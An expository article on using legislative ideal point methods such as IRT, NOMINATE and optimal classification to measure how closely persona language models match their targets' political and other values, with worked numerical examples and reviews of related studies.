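# Using Legislative Ideal Point Methods to Measure How Faithfully Persona Models Reproduce a Target's Values

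## Persona models, their targets and what it means to match values

A persona model is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or population would. That person or population is its target. Many researchers prefer the terms "digital twin" or "digital persona". Researchers use persona models to test questionnaires, to stand in for survey respondents who are hard to reach, and to guess how people would react to a product or policy. All these uses depend on value fidelity, which is how closely the model's positions match its target's.

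Political scientists have a similar problem with legislators, whose votes are on record but whose convictions nobody can observe. Since the early 1980s they have used statistical methods to turn voting records into positions on a scale, and these methods don't require the voters to be human. It is an open question whether those positions can also measure a persona model's value fidelity, and whether they can do so better than a count of matching answers or a grader's score.

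### How people make persona models

The simplest way to create a persona model is to list a person's age, gender, race and political leaning in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared this with richer material from the same 1,052 U.S. adults: a paragraph each person wrote about themselves, their survey answers, and the transcript of a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer. The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model gave the person's own answer 60.4% of the time with the demographic description and 59.7% with the self-written paragraph. It reached about 69% with either the surveys or the interviews, and 72.8% with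 both.

A record of past answers can be very long. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each, a full record runs to about 128,000 characters. Some researchers put the whole record in the prompt. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, worked with a Dutch household panel. They instead gave the model a summary of the person and the person's earlier answers closest to the new question, and adding those answers helped.

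Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself rather than its prompt. The evidence on it is mixed. Park and colleagues got their best result, 75.2%, with fine-tuning, but they trained on other participants' answers to the test questions, which are not available for a new question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined two models that other teams had fine-tuned on people's earlier answers, and both tracked the individual less well than before the training.

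### One person or a whole population

When the target is one person, value fidelity depends on how close the persona model's position is to the person's. The person's position is itself a little imprecise. When Park and colleagues repeated their questions after two weeks, participants gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. This retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a persona model could in principle exceed it. Suppose a person would answer yes to some question nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that always answers yes will match theirs 90% of the time. For agreement scores, *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) is therefore not quite right to treat self-consistency as the ceiling on any copy's fidelity. Its suggestion to compare the copy with the range of answers the person might have given, instead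 of the one they happened to give, holds up better.

A population has no single position, so distance alone cannot show whether persona models match it. If five voters are far to the left and five are equally far to the right, ten persona models in the centre would match the voters' average position perfectly but resemble none of them. Simulated samples do tend to have too little spread. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated respondents with Singaporean answers to the World Values Survey and finds that the simulated answers retain on average only 23 to 24% of the real spread, measured by standard deviation. The exception was homosexuality, a contested question in Singapore, where the simulated answers retained about two thirds or more of the spread.

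Matching a population's answers does not guarantee matching each individual's, or vice versa. Ahn and colleagues point out that if simulated answers fit the population perfectly, shuffling them among the people would preserve that fit but destroy the fit to each person. Conversely, if 70% of a group would say yes and every persona model in it gives the most likely answer, each model is right 70% of the time, but the simulated group is unanimous. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), as the researchers gave the model a fuller profile of each person, its answers to a question about media habits came closer to the true distribution, but its accuracy for individuals fell.

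Populations also have patterns in which opinions go together, and these patterns matter when placing people on a scale. In Park and colleagues' data, the persona models' answers were more one-dimensional than those of the human sample. A single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in the human answers, compared with 43% for persona models given only demographic prompts and 24% for those given interviews and surveys.

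### Votes, ideal points and what a choice reveals

Any such scale is built from a response matrix, a table with one row per voter or model, one column per question, and the answer in each cell. Political scientists call each question an item. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses a matrix from the 106th U.S. House of Representatives with 1,073 columns and 444,326 recorded votes. A persona model adds a row. If it answers the same items as its target, the two rows can be compared item by item.

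An ideal point is the position a voter likes best, and ideal point methods assume that a voter likes a policy less the further it is from that point. For example, a legislator who thinks the right minimum wage is 15 dollars an hour will vote to raise it from 10 to 14 but against raising it from 14 to 25, because 14 is closer to 15 than either 10 or 25 is. An analyst who sees only the votes estimates her ideal point by finding the position that best explains many of them, using equations that allow for some error in each vote.

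People often say that legislators' votes "reveal" their preferences. Economists use the word for preferences that an observer infers from real choices, as opposed to the stated preferences that people report. A vote in Congress may change the law and may lead to the legislator losing their seat, whereas a persona model's vote on the same bill has neither effect.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a language model's revealed preference. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han treat a model's choices in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed preferences and its general statements of principle as stated ones. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that choices in imagined scenarios, such as trolley problems, are still hypothetical. In their experiments, a model chose between two tasks, such as alphabetising a shorter or a longer list, and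 then had to do the one it chose. By that standard, no persona model has revealed a political position, because nobody can make it live under the laws it votes for. In a weaker sense that is still usable, a persona model's revealed position is the one implied by its choices across many concrete items, however it describes its politics when asked.

Even in the weak sense, the choice of items can change the answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave language models without personas a Swiss questionnaire on policy proposals, then asked a smaller group of models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and mostly with the centre on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referenda, although with only eight models the test could have detected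 only a very strong link. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 referenda and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. A scaling program would still assign it a position between left and right, but its votes seem to reflect a tendency to reject change instead.

Forcing models to answer yes or no can also affect the results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with how they ranked them in moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When those answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few firm choices were left. Some positions in a forced-choice matrix may therefore belong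 to models that had no settled preference.

People can also behave differently when something is at stake, so a persona model can match what a person tells an interviewer and still fail to predict what the person does. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real money. Interviews and surveys had greatly improved predictions of attitudes, but they did not improve predictions of choices in the games. The average error with them was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic prompts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice in each game.

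### Three measures, and why agreement is not enough

The simplest measure of value fidelity is raw agreement, the share of items on which the persona model and its target give the same answer. An ideal point distance is the gap between their estimated positions on a common scale. A rubric score is a grade that a human or another language model assigns to the persona model's answers using written criteria. If the grader is reliable, the score can reflect the persona model's reasons as well as its conclusions.

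Raw agreement ignores the direction of errors. Suppose a target answers 50 yes-or-no items, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and splits evenly between the two. Two persona models each get ten items wrong. Persona A's errors are all left-wing answers to items where the target gave the right-wing one. Persona B's errors are random and happen to fall five each way.

| | Agreement with target | Left-wing answers | Right-wing answers |
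|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 25 | 25 |
| Persona A | 80% | 35 | 15 |
| Persona B | 80% | 25 | 25 |

If every item counts equally, Persona A is well to the left of the target and Persona B has the same position as the target. Anyone who used Persona A to forecast the target's votes would repeatedly err to the left. Persona B is wrong on a fifth of the items, but its distance of zero from the target doesn't show this.

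Another reason Persona B's position is close to the target's is that the target is moderate. If the target had given 45 left-wing answers out of 50, and the persona had the same one-in-five chance of an error on each item, an average of nine left-wing answers would flip to the right and one right-wing answer would flip to the left. The persona would then give 37 left-wing answers on average, so random errors would make it look more moderate than the target.

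Persona models' errors sometimes lean in one political direction. In the first, uncorrected runs of *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), 97% of simulated moderate voters in South Korea chose progressive candidates. But Park and colleagues looked for a partisan lean on 92 items related to ideology and found almost none, at most 0.03 standard deviations.

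A second weakness of raw agreement is that a model can score well without any information about the target. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested persona models of people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset on 164 new outcomes. Accuracy was one minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the answer scale. Models given a person's full record of answers scored 0.748, models given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between predicted and actual answers across people, which shows whether the models can distinguish between people, averaged only 0.20.

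Persona models can be equally accurate but correlate differently with their targets, because accuracy measures how close each answer is to the target's, while correlation measures whether the answers vary across people in the same way. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Persona models that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each. Models that answer 3 and 5 are also off by one point each, but they put the two people in the right order.

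Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer to an item using the average of everyone else's answers. This baseline outperformed the language model in all four datasets they examined, including a political survey. Of the 52 applied studies in their review, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline. The most detailed persona models may do better than these results suggest. On Park and colleagues' survey questions, giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, barely below models prompted with demographics but more than 13 points below models given both interviews and surveys.

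An ideal point distance is less likely than an agreement score to make a persona model look more faithful than it is. Items on which nearly everyone agrees raise an agreement score but reveal almost nothing about where anyone stands, and Clinton and colleagues exclude unanimous votes. A persona model that always gave the most popular answer would land near the middle of the population, so the measure would show its distance from an unusual target.

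### Values outside politics

Votes cover only some of what people mean by values. Mahajan and colleagues used a list of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, respect, justice and creativity, and few of them fit naturally on a left-right scale. Such values may also matter most to how closely a persona resembles its target. Brunet cites experiments in which people judged moral traits to be more essential to someone's identity than memory.

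A persona model that matches its target's politics may still get other things about the target wrong. Two senators with identical voting records have the same ideal point even if only one of them lies to colleagues, so a persona model of the honest senator could match every vote and still lie. In the Twin-2K-500 data, Ahn and colleagues separated out people's stable, question-specific opinions, which made up about half of the variation around the average answer. The language model recovered roughly a quarter of that part on ten items about support for policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 items outside policy. Politics is not always easier to reproduce, though, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

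## How a position is calculated from votes

Calculating an ideal point starts with a rule for how a voter chooses between two options. The standard rule gives a formula with three unknowns for each vote, one describing the voter and two describing the item.

### From two policies to one probability

Clinton and colleagues treat each vote as a choice between two points on a line. One is the policy that follows if the bill passes, ζ (zeta), and the other is the policy that follows if it fails, ψ (psi). The legislator's ideal point is θ (theta). Her utility, meaning how much she likes an outcome, falls with the square of its distance from θ, and each utility also includes a random error:

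U(yea) = −(θ − ζ)² + error

U(nay) = −(θ − ψ)² + error

She votes yea if U(yea) is greater than U(nay). The errors stand for everything that affects her vote apart from her position, such as a favour she owes a colleague or a factory in her district. Clinton and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent across legislators and votes.

When the squares are multiplied out and one line is subtracted from the other, θ² cancels:

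U(yea) − U(nay) = (ψ² − ζ²) + 2(ζ − ψ)θ + difference between the errors

Let σ be the standard deviation of that last term. Dividing by σ gives the probability of a yea vote:

P(yea) = Φ(α + βθ), where α = (ψ² − ζ²)/σ and β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Some papers, including the one by Clinton and colleagues, use βθ − α instead, which reverses the sign of α.

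The legislator who thinks the right minimum wage is 15 dollars is voting on a rise from 10 to 14. Before errors are added, her utility is −1 for the rise and −25 for the status quo. If σ is 20, then α is (100 − 196)/20 = −4.8 and β is 2 × 4/20 = 0.4. Her probability of voting yea is Φ(−4.8 + 0.4 × 15) = Φ(1.2), or 88%. For a colleague whose ideal is 11 dollars, the probability is Φ(−0.4), or 34%.

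The same formula appears in educational testing, where θ is a student's ability and the items are exam questions. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of each answer from the respondent's position and the item's properties. This version is called the two-parameter model because each item has two parameters, α and β. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, another bell-like curve, the same steps lead to a logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), in place of Φ. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the logistic form. After rescaling, the logistic function and Φ are almost the same.

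The formula can describe a persona model's answers even if the model has no utility at all. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, acknowledge an "as if" quality when the formula is applied to legislators too. On their more cautious reading, the formula approximates how often voters at different positions choose each option. That approximation is enough for measuring a persona model, and we can check how good it is against the model's answers.

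### Discrimination and the cutpoint

β is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates respondents at different positions. If β is large, the probability of a yes climbs from near zero to near one over a short stretch of the scale. If β is zero, the answer carries no information about position. A negative β means that the yes side is the left-wing side. In the 106th House, Clinton and colleagues found that 1,007 of the 1,073 votes clearly discriminated between left and right. The 66 others were mostly lopsided, and only two of them were closer than 60 to 40.

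The cutpoint is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to answer yes or no. It equals −α/β, and *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (Clinton and Jackman 2009) shows that this is the midpoint between the two policies, (ζ + ψ)/2. In the minimum wage example, the cutpoint is 12 dollars. A respondent whose ideal is above that will probably vote for the rise.

An analyst can estimate the midpoint from votes, but not the two policies on either side of it. A rise from 8 to 16 dollars also has its midpoint at 12, and if σ were 40 rather than 20, α and β would again be −4.8 and 0.4. Every legislator would then have the same probability of voting yea as before. The analyst therefore can't tell a vote between distant policies with a lot of noise from a vote between close policies with little noise. This is convenient for persona models, because many survey questions present a single statement without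 an alternative. The analyst needs only α and β, and can estimate both from the answers.

Surveys often offer graded answers, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For such answers, an ordinal IRT model gives each item several cutpoints, such as three for an item with four possible answers. The probability of choosing answer k or higher is Φ(β(θ − c)), where c is the cutpoint just below answer k. *Ideal Point Estimation* (Carroll 2023), an annotated guide to the field, lists an ordinal model of this general type for votes in the United Nations General Assembly.

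Graded answers carry more information than a yes or no, but the analyst has to decide what the middle answer means. Some of the language models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often answered "depends" when that option was available. If "depends" expresses a moderate opinion, it belongs between yes and no. If it evades the question, an ordinal model will wrongly move the language model's estimated position towards the centre, and it would be safer to treat the answer as missing, as Clinton and Jackman do with legislators' abstentions.

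### Estimating voters and items together

In a real legislature the analyst observes only the votes, so θ, α and β are all unknown. For 100 senators and 534 votes, Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns. If the senators' positions were known, regressing the votes on them would give α and β for each item, and if α and β were known, another regression would give the positions. The program Clinton and colleagues use therefore starts from arbitrary values and alternates between the two regressions thousands of times. The votes alone do not fix the scale's direction, origin or unit, so the analyst has to set them.

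Their approach is Bayesian, which means it combines the votes with a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst assumes about the unknowns before seeing any votes. With hundreds of votes the prior usually makes little difference, but it matters a lot for a respondent who always takes the same side. If a persona model gives the right-wing answer to every item, moving its estimated position further right always improves the fit, so the best-fitting position is infinite. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but then the analyst's assumption, rather than the answers, determines how far right the persona is placed. Clinton and Jackman warn that estimates also depend on the prior when there are few voters or few votes. This is likely to be common in studies of persona models.

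### NOMINATE and optimal classification

The best-known alternative is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It also estimates items and voters in turn, but with a different utility curve. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, a guide to the W-NOMINATE version by Poole, Lewis and colleagues, gives utility as a bell-shaped curve, b × exp(−w²d²/2). Here d is the distance between the policy and the voter's ideal point, b sets how much position matters relative to error, and w sets the width of the bell.

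The two curves are nearly identical close to the ideal point and very different far from it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighter jets and must choose between buying 1,000 and 998. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) utility, she is almost indifferent because both numbers are far too high. With quadratic utility, she cares much more about this choice than about one between 60 and 58, because the gap in squared distance is 3,996 rather than 236.

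Bell-shaped (Gaussian) utility fits voting records better than quadratic utility. Carroll and colleagues fitted a flexible model with a parameter that equals 0 for quadratic utility and 1 for Gaussian, and their estimate for the 109th Senate was 0.996. Results were similar for the Supreme Court, the European Parliament and the California legislature. But the choice of utility made little difference to the senators' estimated positions, which correlated with those from the flexible model at 0.950 under quadratic utility and 0.958 under Gaussian.

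NOMINATE and the Bayesian model agree best when there are many voters and many votes and a single dimension explains most of the votes. In the 106th House, Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two sets of positions. The main difference was that the Bayesian model spread the most left-wing Democrats further apart. W-NOMINATE excludes votes in which the losing side has less than 2.5% of the total, and these lopsided votes help distinguish extreme members from merely partisan ones.

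By default, W-NOMINATE drops anyone who has voted fewer than 20 times, so using it on a short questionnaire requires changing that setting. It also confines positions to the range from −1 to 1, so a persona model that exaggerates its target's views can't be placed beyond the end of the scale, however extreme its answers are.

Optimal classification, which Poole introduced in 2000, makes fewer assumptions. It requires only that voters prefer closer policies to more distant ones, with distance counting equally in both directions, according to *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works* on Voteview, a website of congressional voting data. It assumes no particular utility curve or distribution of errors. The program looks for the arrangement of voters and cutpoints that puts as many votes as possible on the correct side.

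In one dimension, optimal classification gives only the order of the voters. It could show that a persona model is to the left of its target with 40 human voters between them, but not how far apart they are on the scale. In two dimensions, each vote becomes a line that separates the yeas from the nays. With 500 votes, the lines can divide the plane into as many as 125,251 regions, most of them tiny, so a voter's record determines the voter's position almost exactly. According to Voteview, with at least 100 legislators and about 500 votes, the positions are virtually identical to those from methods with stronger assumptions.

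Unlike W-NOMINATE, optimal classification also works when voters make no errors. Models like NOMINATE use voting errors to estimate the distances between legislators. If a few legislators near a cutpoint vote the "wrong" way and those further off almost never do, the pattern shows how far apart they are. If everybody to the right of each cutpoint votes yea and everybody to the left votes nay, the analyst can stretch any part of the scale without making the fit worse. Persona models may come closer to this error-free pattern than people do, since Park and colleagues found that the models' answers were more one-dimensional than human answers. An analysis of persona models alone could therefore get their order right and the distances between them wrong. Including human voters would help because their inconsistent votes provide information about distance.

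### How precise a position is

Each ideal point is an estimate, so the distance between two of them combines the errors in both. Researchers measure these errors in three main ways.

One way to estimate the standard error of a position is to add up the information from each item and divide one by the square root of the total. In the logistic model, an item contributes β²P(1 − P), where P is the respondent's probability of answering yes. This is greatest at the item's cutpoint, where P is one half, and falls quickly on either side. An item with β = 2 contributes 1.0 for a respondent at its cutpoint, 0.42 for one who is a unit away and 0.07 for one who is two units away.

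This calculation treats α and β as known. Older versions of NOMINATE did the same, and Lewis and Poole (2003), in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap*, show how much this can affect the standard errors. They used the fitted model to calculate the probability of each vote in the 90th Senate, then simulated 1,000 new sets of votes from those probabilities. They estimated the senators' positions from each set and measured how much the positions varied. On the main dimension, the older standard errors were about half as large as those from this procedure, called a parametric bootstrap.

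Even the corrected standard errors on the main dimension were small, between 0.03 and 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1 across the three chambers studied. The exceptions included Charles Goodell, who joined the Senate in September 1968 and cast only 31 usable votes. The position of a persona model that has answered only 31 questions would be similarly uncertain. In W-NOMINATE, senators near the ends of the scale also had smaller errors, but only because the program left their estimated positions little room to move. A small standard error for an extreme persona model could have the same cause.

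The Bayesian model estimates uncertainty along with the positions. It produces thousands of plausible sets of positions, and the analyst can calculate the share of sets in which a claim holds. Clinton and colleagues used this to estimate a 98% probability that Susan Collins was the median member of the 106th Senate. The same calculation would give the probability that a persona model is to the left of its target, or within half a unit of it. For very large datasets, Seo and colleagues offer a faster method based on item information that also accounts for uncertainty about the items. Its standard errors closely match those from the bootstrap.

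### Five items, two persona models

Suppose five items have cutpoints at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and we know from earlier human votes that the probability of a yes is logistic(2(θ − c)), where c is the item's cutpoint. In the earlier notation, β is 2 and α is −2c. A target and two persona models, A and B (not the pair in the 50-item example), answer as follows.

| | Item 1 (c = −2) | Item 2 (c = −1) | Item 3 (c = 0) | Item 4 (c = 1) | Item 5 (c = 2) | Position | Standard error |
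|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Persona A | yes | yes | no | no | no | −0.51 | 0.71 |
| Persona B | no | no | yes | yes | no | −0.51 | 0.71 |

Because the five items have the same discrimination, the best-fitting position is the one where the probabilities of a yes add up to the number of yeses. The target gave four yeses, so its position is 1.56, where the probabilities are 0.999, 0.994, 0.958, 0.755 and 0.294, which add up to 4. Persona A gave two, so its position is −0.51, where the probabilities are 0.952, 0.728, 0.266, 0.047 and 0.007, which add up to 2.

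Persona A is 2.07 units to the left of the target. The standard error of that gap is the square root of 0.75² + 0.71², or about 1.04. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 4.1, so five items are barely enough to show that the two positions differ.

The items also differ in how much information they provide. Items 4 and 5 supply 89% of the information about the target's position, and items 1 and 2 supply less than 2%. For persona A, items 2 and 3 supply 80%. Using only items near the target's position would therefore measure the target well but reveal much less about a persona model whose position is far from the target's.

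A prior would make persona A look more faithful without any change in its answers. With a standard normal prior, the default in one common software package, the most probable positions are 1.01 for the target and −0.34 for the persona, and the gap shrinks from 2.07 to 1.35. This happens because the prior assumes that everyone is probably near zero, and five items are too few to outweigh that assumption.

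With ten times as many similar items, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The standard error of the gap would fall to 0.33, and the same prior would reduce the gap only to 1.96. With that error, even a persona model with exactly the same position as its target would appear about a quarter of a unit away on average.

Asking the persona model the same five questions ten times would not have the same effect. Repetition averages out the randomness in its answers, but if the model misinterprets item 3, it may well do so all ten times. The standard errors also assume that, given the persona's position, its answer to one item doesn't affect its answer to another. That assumption may fail if the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

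### Person fit

Persona B says yes to items 3 and 4 and no to the rest. It has two yeses, like persona A, so it gets the same position. Its standard error is the same too, because item information depends on the position, not on which answers led to it. Both personas agree with the target on three of the five items, so agreement, distance and standard error can't be used to choose between them.

But their answers differ on four of the five items. Persona A answers exactly as a voter at −0.51 most likely would, saying yes to every item with a cutpoint to the left of that position and no to every item with a cutpoint to the right. Persona B says no to two items that such a voter would probably support and yes to two that such a voter would probably oppose, so its estimated position correctly predicts only one of its five answers.

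Person fit measures how plausible a respondent's pattern of answers is under the fitted model. The probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its answers. At a position of −0.51, persona A's pattern has a probability of 48% and persona B's about 0.016%, so B's is about 3,000 (e⁸) times less likely. Some patterns are rare because there are many possible ones, so it helps to compare B only with other respondents who have two yeses. Among them, 85% should answer exactly as A does, and only about one in 1,600 should have a pattern as unlikely as B's.

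Long questionnaires have too many possible answer patterns to list, so the analyst can instead take the logarithm of the observed pattern's probability, subtract its expected value for someone at that position, and divide by its standard deviation. The result is about 0.7 for persona A and −6.1 for persona B. With only five items, this statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution, but B's value is clearly a warning that the position describes its answers poorly.

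Optimal classification would put persona B either to the left of every cutpoint or between items 4 and 5, where the target is. Each of these positions gets two of its answers wrong, while −0.51 gets four wrong. Depending on which two answers one treats as mistakes, persona B is either on the far left or a close match to the target. The logistic model puts it between the two because it penalises very surprising answers heavily, and either of the other positions would make some of its answers extremely surprising. When two methods that normally agree place a persona model so differently, its position probably means little.

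Reports of a persona model's position should therefore include its person fit. A reader who saw only the positions would conclude that A and B were equally faithful, left-leaning versions of the target. That description is fair for A and helps predict its answers to new items, but it would be misleading for B.

Some methods build person fit into the estimates. Carroll and colleagues gave each legislator a separate weight for how strongly position affects their votes. In simulated data with 100 legislators and 1,000 votes, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.917 with the true ones. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts for individual votes by adding a term γ (gamma) to the formula, giving Φ(α + βθ + γ), and penalising every vote for which γ isn't zero. The few votes that still have a nonzero γ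 are those that don't match the rest of the legislator's record. For a persona model, a list of such answers would show which topics it gets wrong. This method needs far more than five items, though, because we can't tell from persona B's answers which of them are the exceptions.

A persona model can also fit too well. In the 50-item version of the example, a typical voter at −0.51 would depart from persona A's neat pattern on about six items. A model that never departed from it would score 2.3 standard deviations above the expected value. Its position might be right, but its votes would be more consistent than those of a typical person with that position.

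Some people combine opinions that rarely go together, so they fit the ideal point model poorly, and a faithful persona model of such a person should fit poorly in the same way. It is therefore useful to compare the persona's fit with the target's, and to compare the items on which each departs from the ideal point model. In the example, the target's answers are the most likely pattern for anyone with four yeses, so persona B's odd combination of answers cannot have come from the target.

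## Putting a model and its target on the same scale

The 2.07-unit gap between persona A and its target is meaningful because both answered the same five items and the analyst scored both with the same cutpoints and discriminations. If the two positions came from separate analyses, subtracting one from the other would be like subtracting a Celsius temperature from a Fahrenheit one. Researchers who place language models among judges, parties or voters face the same problem.

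### What votes cannot settle

Suppose an analyst moves every voter and every cutpoint half a unit to the right. Each voter is as far from each cutpoint as before, so the probability of every vote stays the same. The analyst could also double all the positions and cutpoints and halve the discriminations, or flip the scale so that left becomes right. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, describe such changes with one equation:

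θ = δ₁ + δ₂θ*

Here θ is a voter's position on one scale and θ* is the same voter's position on another. δ₁ (delta) is the shift and δ₂ is the stretch, and a negative δ₂ flips the scale. Substituting this into the formula for a vote gives:

α + βθ = (α + βδ₁) + (βδ₂)θ*

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, with α + βδ₁ in place of α and βδ₂ in place of β. Each vote has the same probability on both scales, so collecting more votes would not show which scale is correct.

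In one dimension, the analyst has to choose an origin, a unit and a direction. Giving two voters fixed positions settles all three. In two dimensions, the analyst could also rotate the map, or stretch it more in one direction than another, without changing the fit. The analyst then has to set six numbers, and can do so by fixing both coordinates of three voters who are not on one line. In general, d dimensions require d + 1 fixed voters and d(d + 1) numbers.

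Another approach in two dimensions is to require that positions on each axis have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that the two axes be uncorrelated. This supplies five of the six numbers. The map can still rotate, and the analyst still has to decide which end of each axis is which. Rotating the map does not change the distance between a persona model and its target, but stretching an axis can. If one persona differs from the target by one unit on economics and another by one unit on religion, doubling the religious axis makes the second persona look twice as unfaithful as the first.

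### Choosing an origin and a unit

Bafumi and Herron (2010), in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, compared American voters with members of Congress on a scale that they fixed by placing the House Democrat David Wu at −1 and the House Republican Chris Chocola at 1. They also required some other politicians to fall on the expected side of zero, including Barack Obama on the left and John McCain on the right. One unit on this scale is half the distance between Wu and Chocola, which is easy to explain to anyone familiar with their politics.

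The pinned actors should be people, not persona models. Suppose a researcher pins a "typical Democrat" persona at −1 and a "typical Republican" persona at 1, but the language model exaggerates party differences, so the two personas are three human standard deviations apart. One unit then equals 1.5 standard deviations. A persona 0.75 standard deviations from its target would appear only half a unit away, so the exaggeration would make the model's other personas look more faithful.

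Another option is to standardise the human population's ideal points to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A gap of 0.5 between a persona and its target is then half a standard deviation of human opinion. The same disagreement will look smaller in a more divided population, because the standard deviation is larger there.

Standardising the scale to the humans alone matters. Suppose 100 people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 400 persona models have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The pooled group has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.66. On a scale standardised to that group, the average person would be at 1.22 and appear well to the right, and a gap of one human standard deviation would become 1.52 units. Adding more personas would change both figures again, even if nobody's opinions changed.

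### Bridging two groups

Fixing the scale separately for people and for persona models does not make their positions comparable. Lewis and Tausanovitch show that if two groups share no items and no respondents, either group's scale can be shifted or stretched without affecting the fit of the other. The analyst therefore needs a bridge between the scales, such as shared items or respondents.

One kind of bridge is a respondent who belongs to both groups. *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) puts the House and the Senate on one scale using 650 legislators who had served in both. This works if the legislators kept the same positions when they changed chambers. A persona model and its target can't be bridged this way, because treating them as one respondent would set the distance the researcher wants to measure to zero.

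Two sets of items can still be linked through people who have responded to both. *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures* (Shor and McCarty 2010; journal article 2011) compares state legislatures, which vote on different bills, by using a recurring questionnaire for state legislative candidates. Candidates who won office had both questionnaire answers and a voting record, so they connected the votes in their own chamber to questions that candidates elsewhere had also answered. Legislators could then be compared across states, chambers and years, and with members of Congress. The data later covered all 99 state legislative chambers.

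Researchers could place a persona model of a state legislator on such a scale by having it answer the questionnaire, without having it vote on any of the state's bills. This assumes that the model's position on the questionnaire matches its position when it votes, but Barmettler's comparison of a Swiss questionnaire with Swiss referenda suggests that this may not hold for language models.

Most studies of persona models will need the other kind of bridge, items that both groups answer. These items can be ratings instead of votes. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* (Saiegh, 2015) placed 11,245 people from eighteen Latin American countries on one scale using their ratings of leaders known throughout the region, such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama.

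A bridge item must have the same α and β for both groups, not just the same wording. The analyst can't check this with only one shared item, because some shift and stretch will always make the two groups' values match. With several shared items, the analyst can check whether the same shift and stretch works for all of them.

Suppose three items have cutpoints of −1, 0 and 1 on a scale estimated from people, and −2, 0 and 2 on a scale estimated separately from persona models. Halving the persona cutpoints makes all three match. As a further check, the discriminations before this rescaling should be half as large on the persona scale as on the human scale. But if the third persona cutpoint were 0.5, no single shift and stretch would fit all three items, and at least one would be working differently for the personas.

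### Calibrating on people first

Once people and persona models have answered the same items, an analyst can estimate their positions in two ways. In joint estimation, the analyst puts all the answers in one response matrix and estimates every position and item parameter together. In fixed calibration, the analyst first estimates α and β from people's answers alone, then holds those values fixed and finds the position that best explains each persona's answers, as in the five-item example.

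With fixed calibration, adding a thousand personas does not change the position of the first. A persona's position is also easy to interpret, because it is the position of the person whose answers most resemble the persona's. If personas use the items differently from people, the item parameters stay the same and the personas show poor person fit. The main drawback is that the researcher needs enough human answers to every item.

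The fixed item parameters are estimates from the human data, so a Bayesian analyst would calculate the distance under many plausible sets of them.

In joint estimation, the larger group has more influence on the item parameters. This is a serious risk with persona models because it is easy to create many of them. A study with 1,000 people and ten personas of each would have 10,000 persona rows, so the item parameters would mostly describe how the language model answers. If the personas differ mainly in how readily they reject any change, the main axis may run from accepting change to rejecting it, even if the people in the data are divided between left and right.

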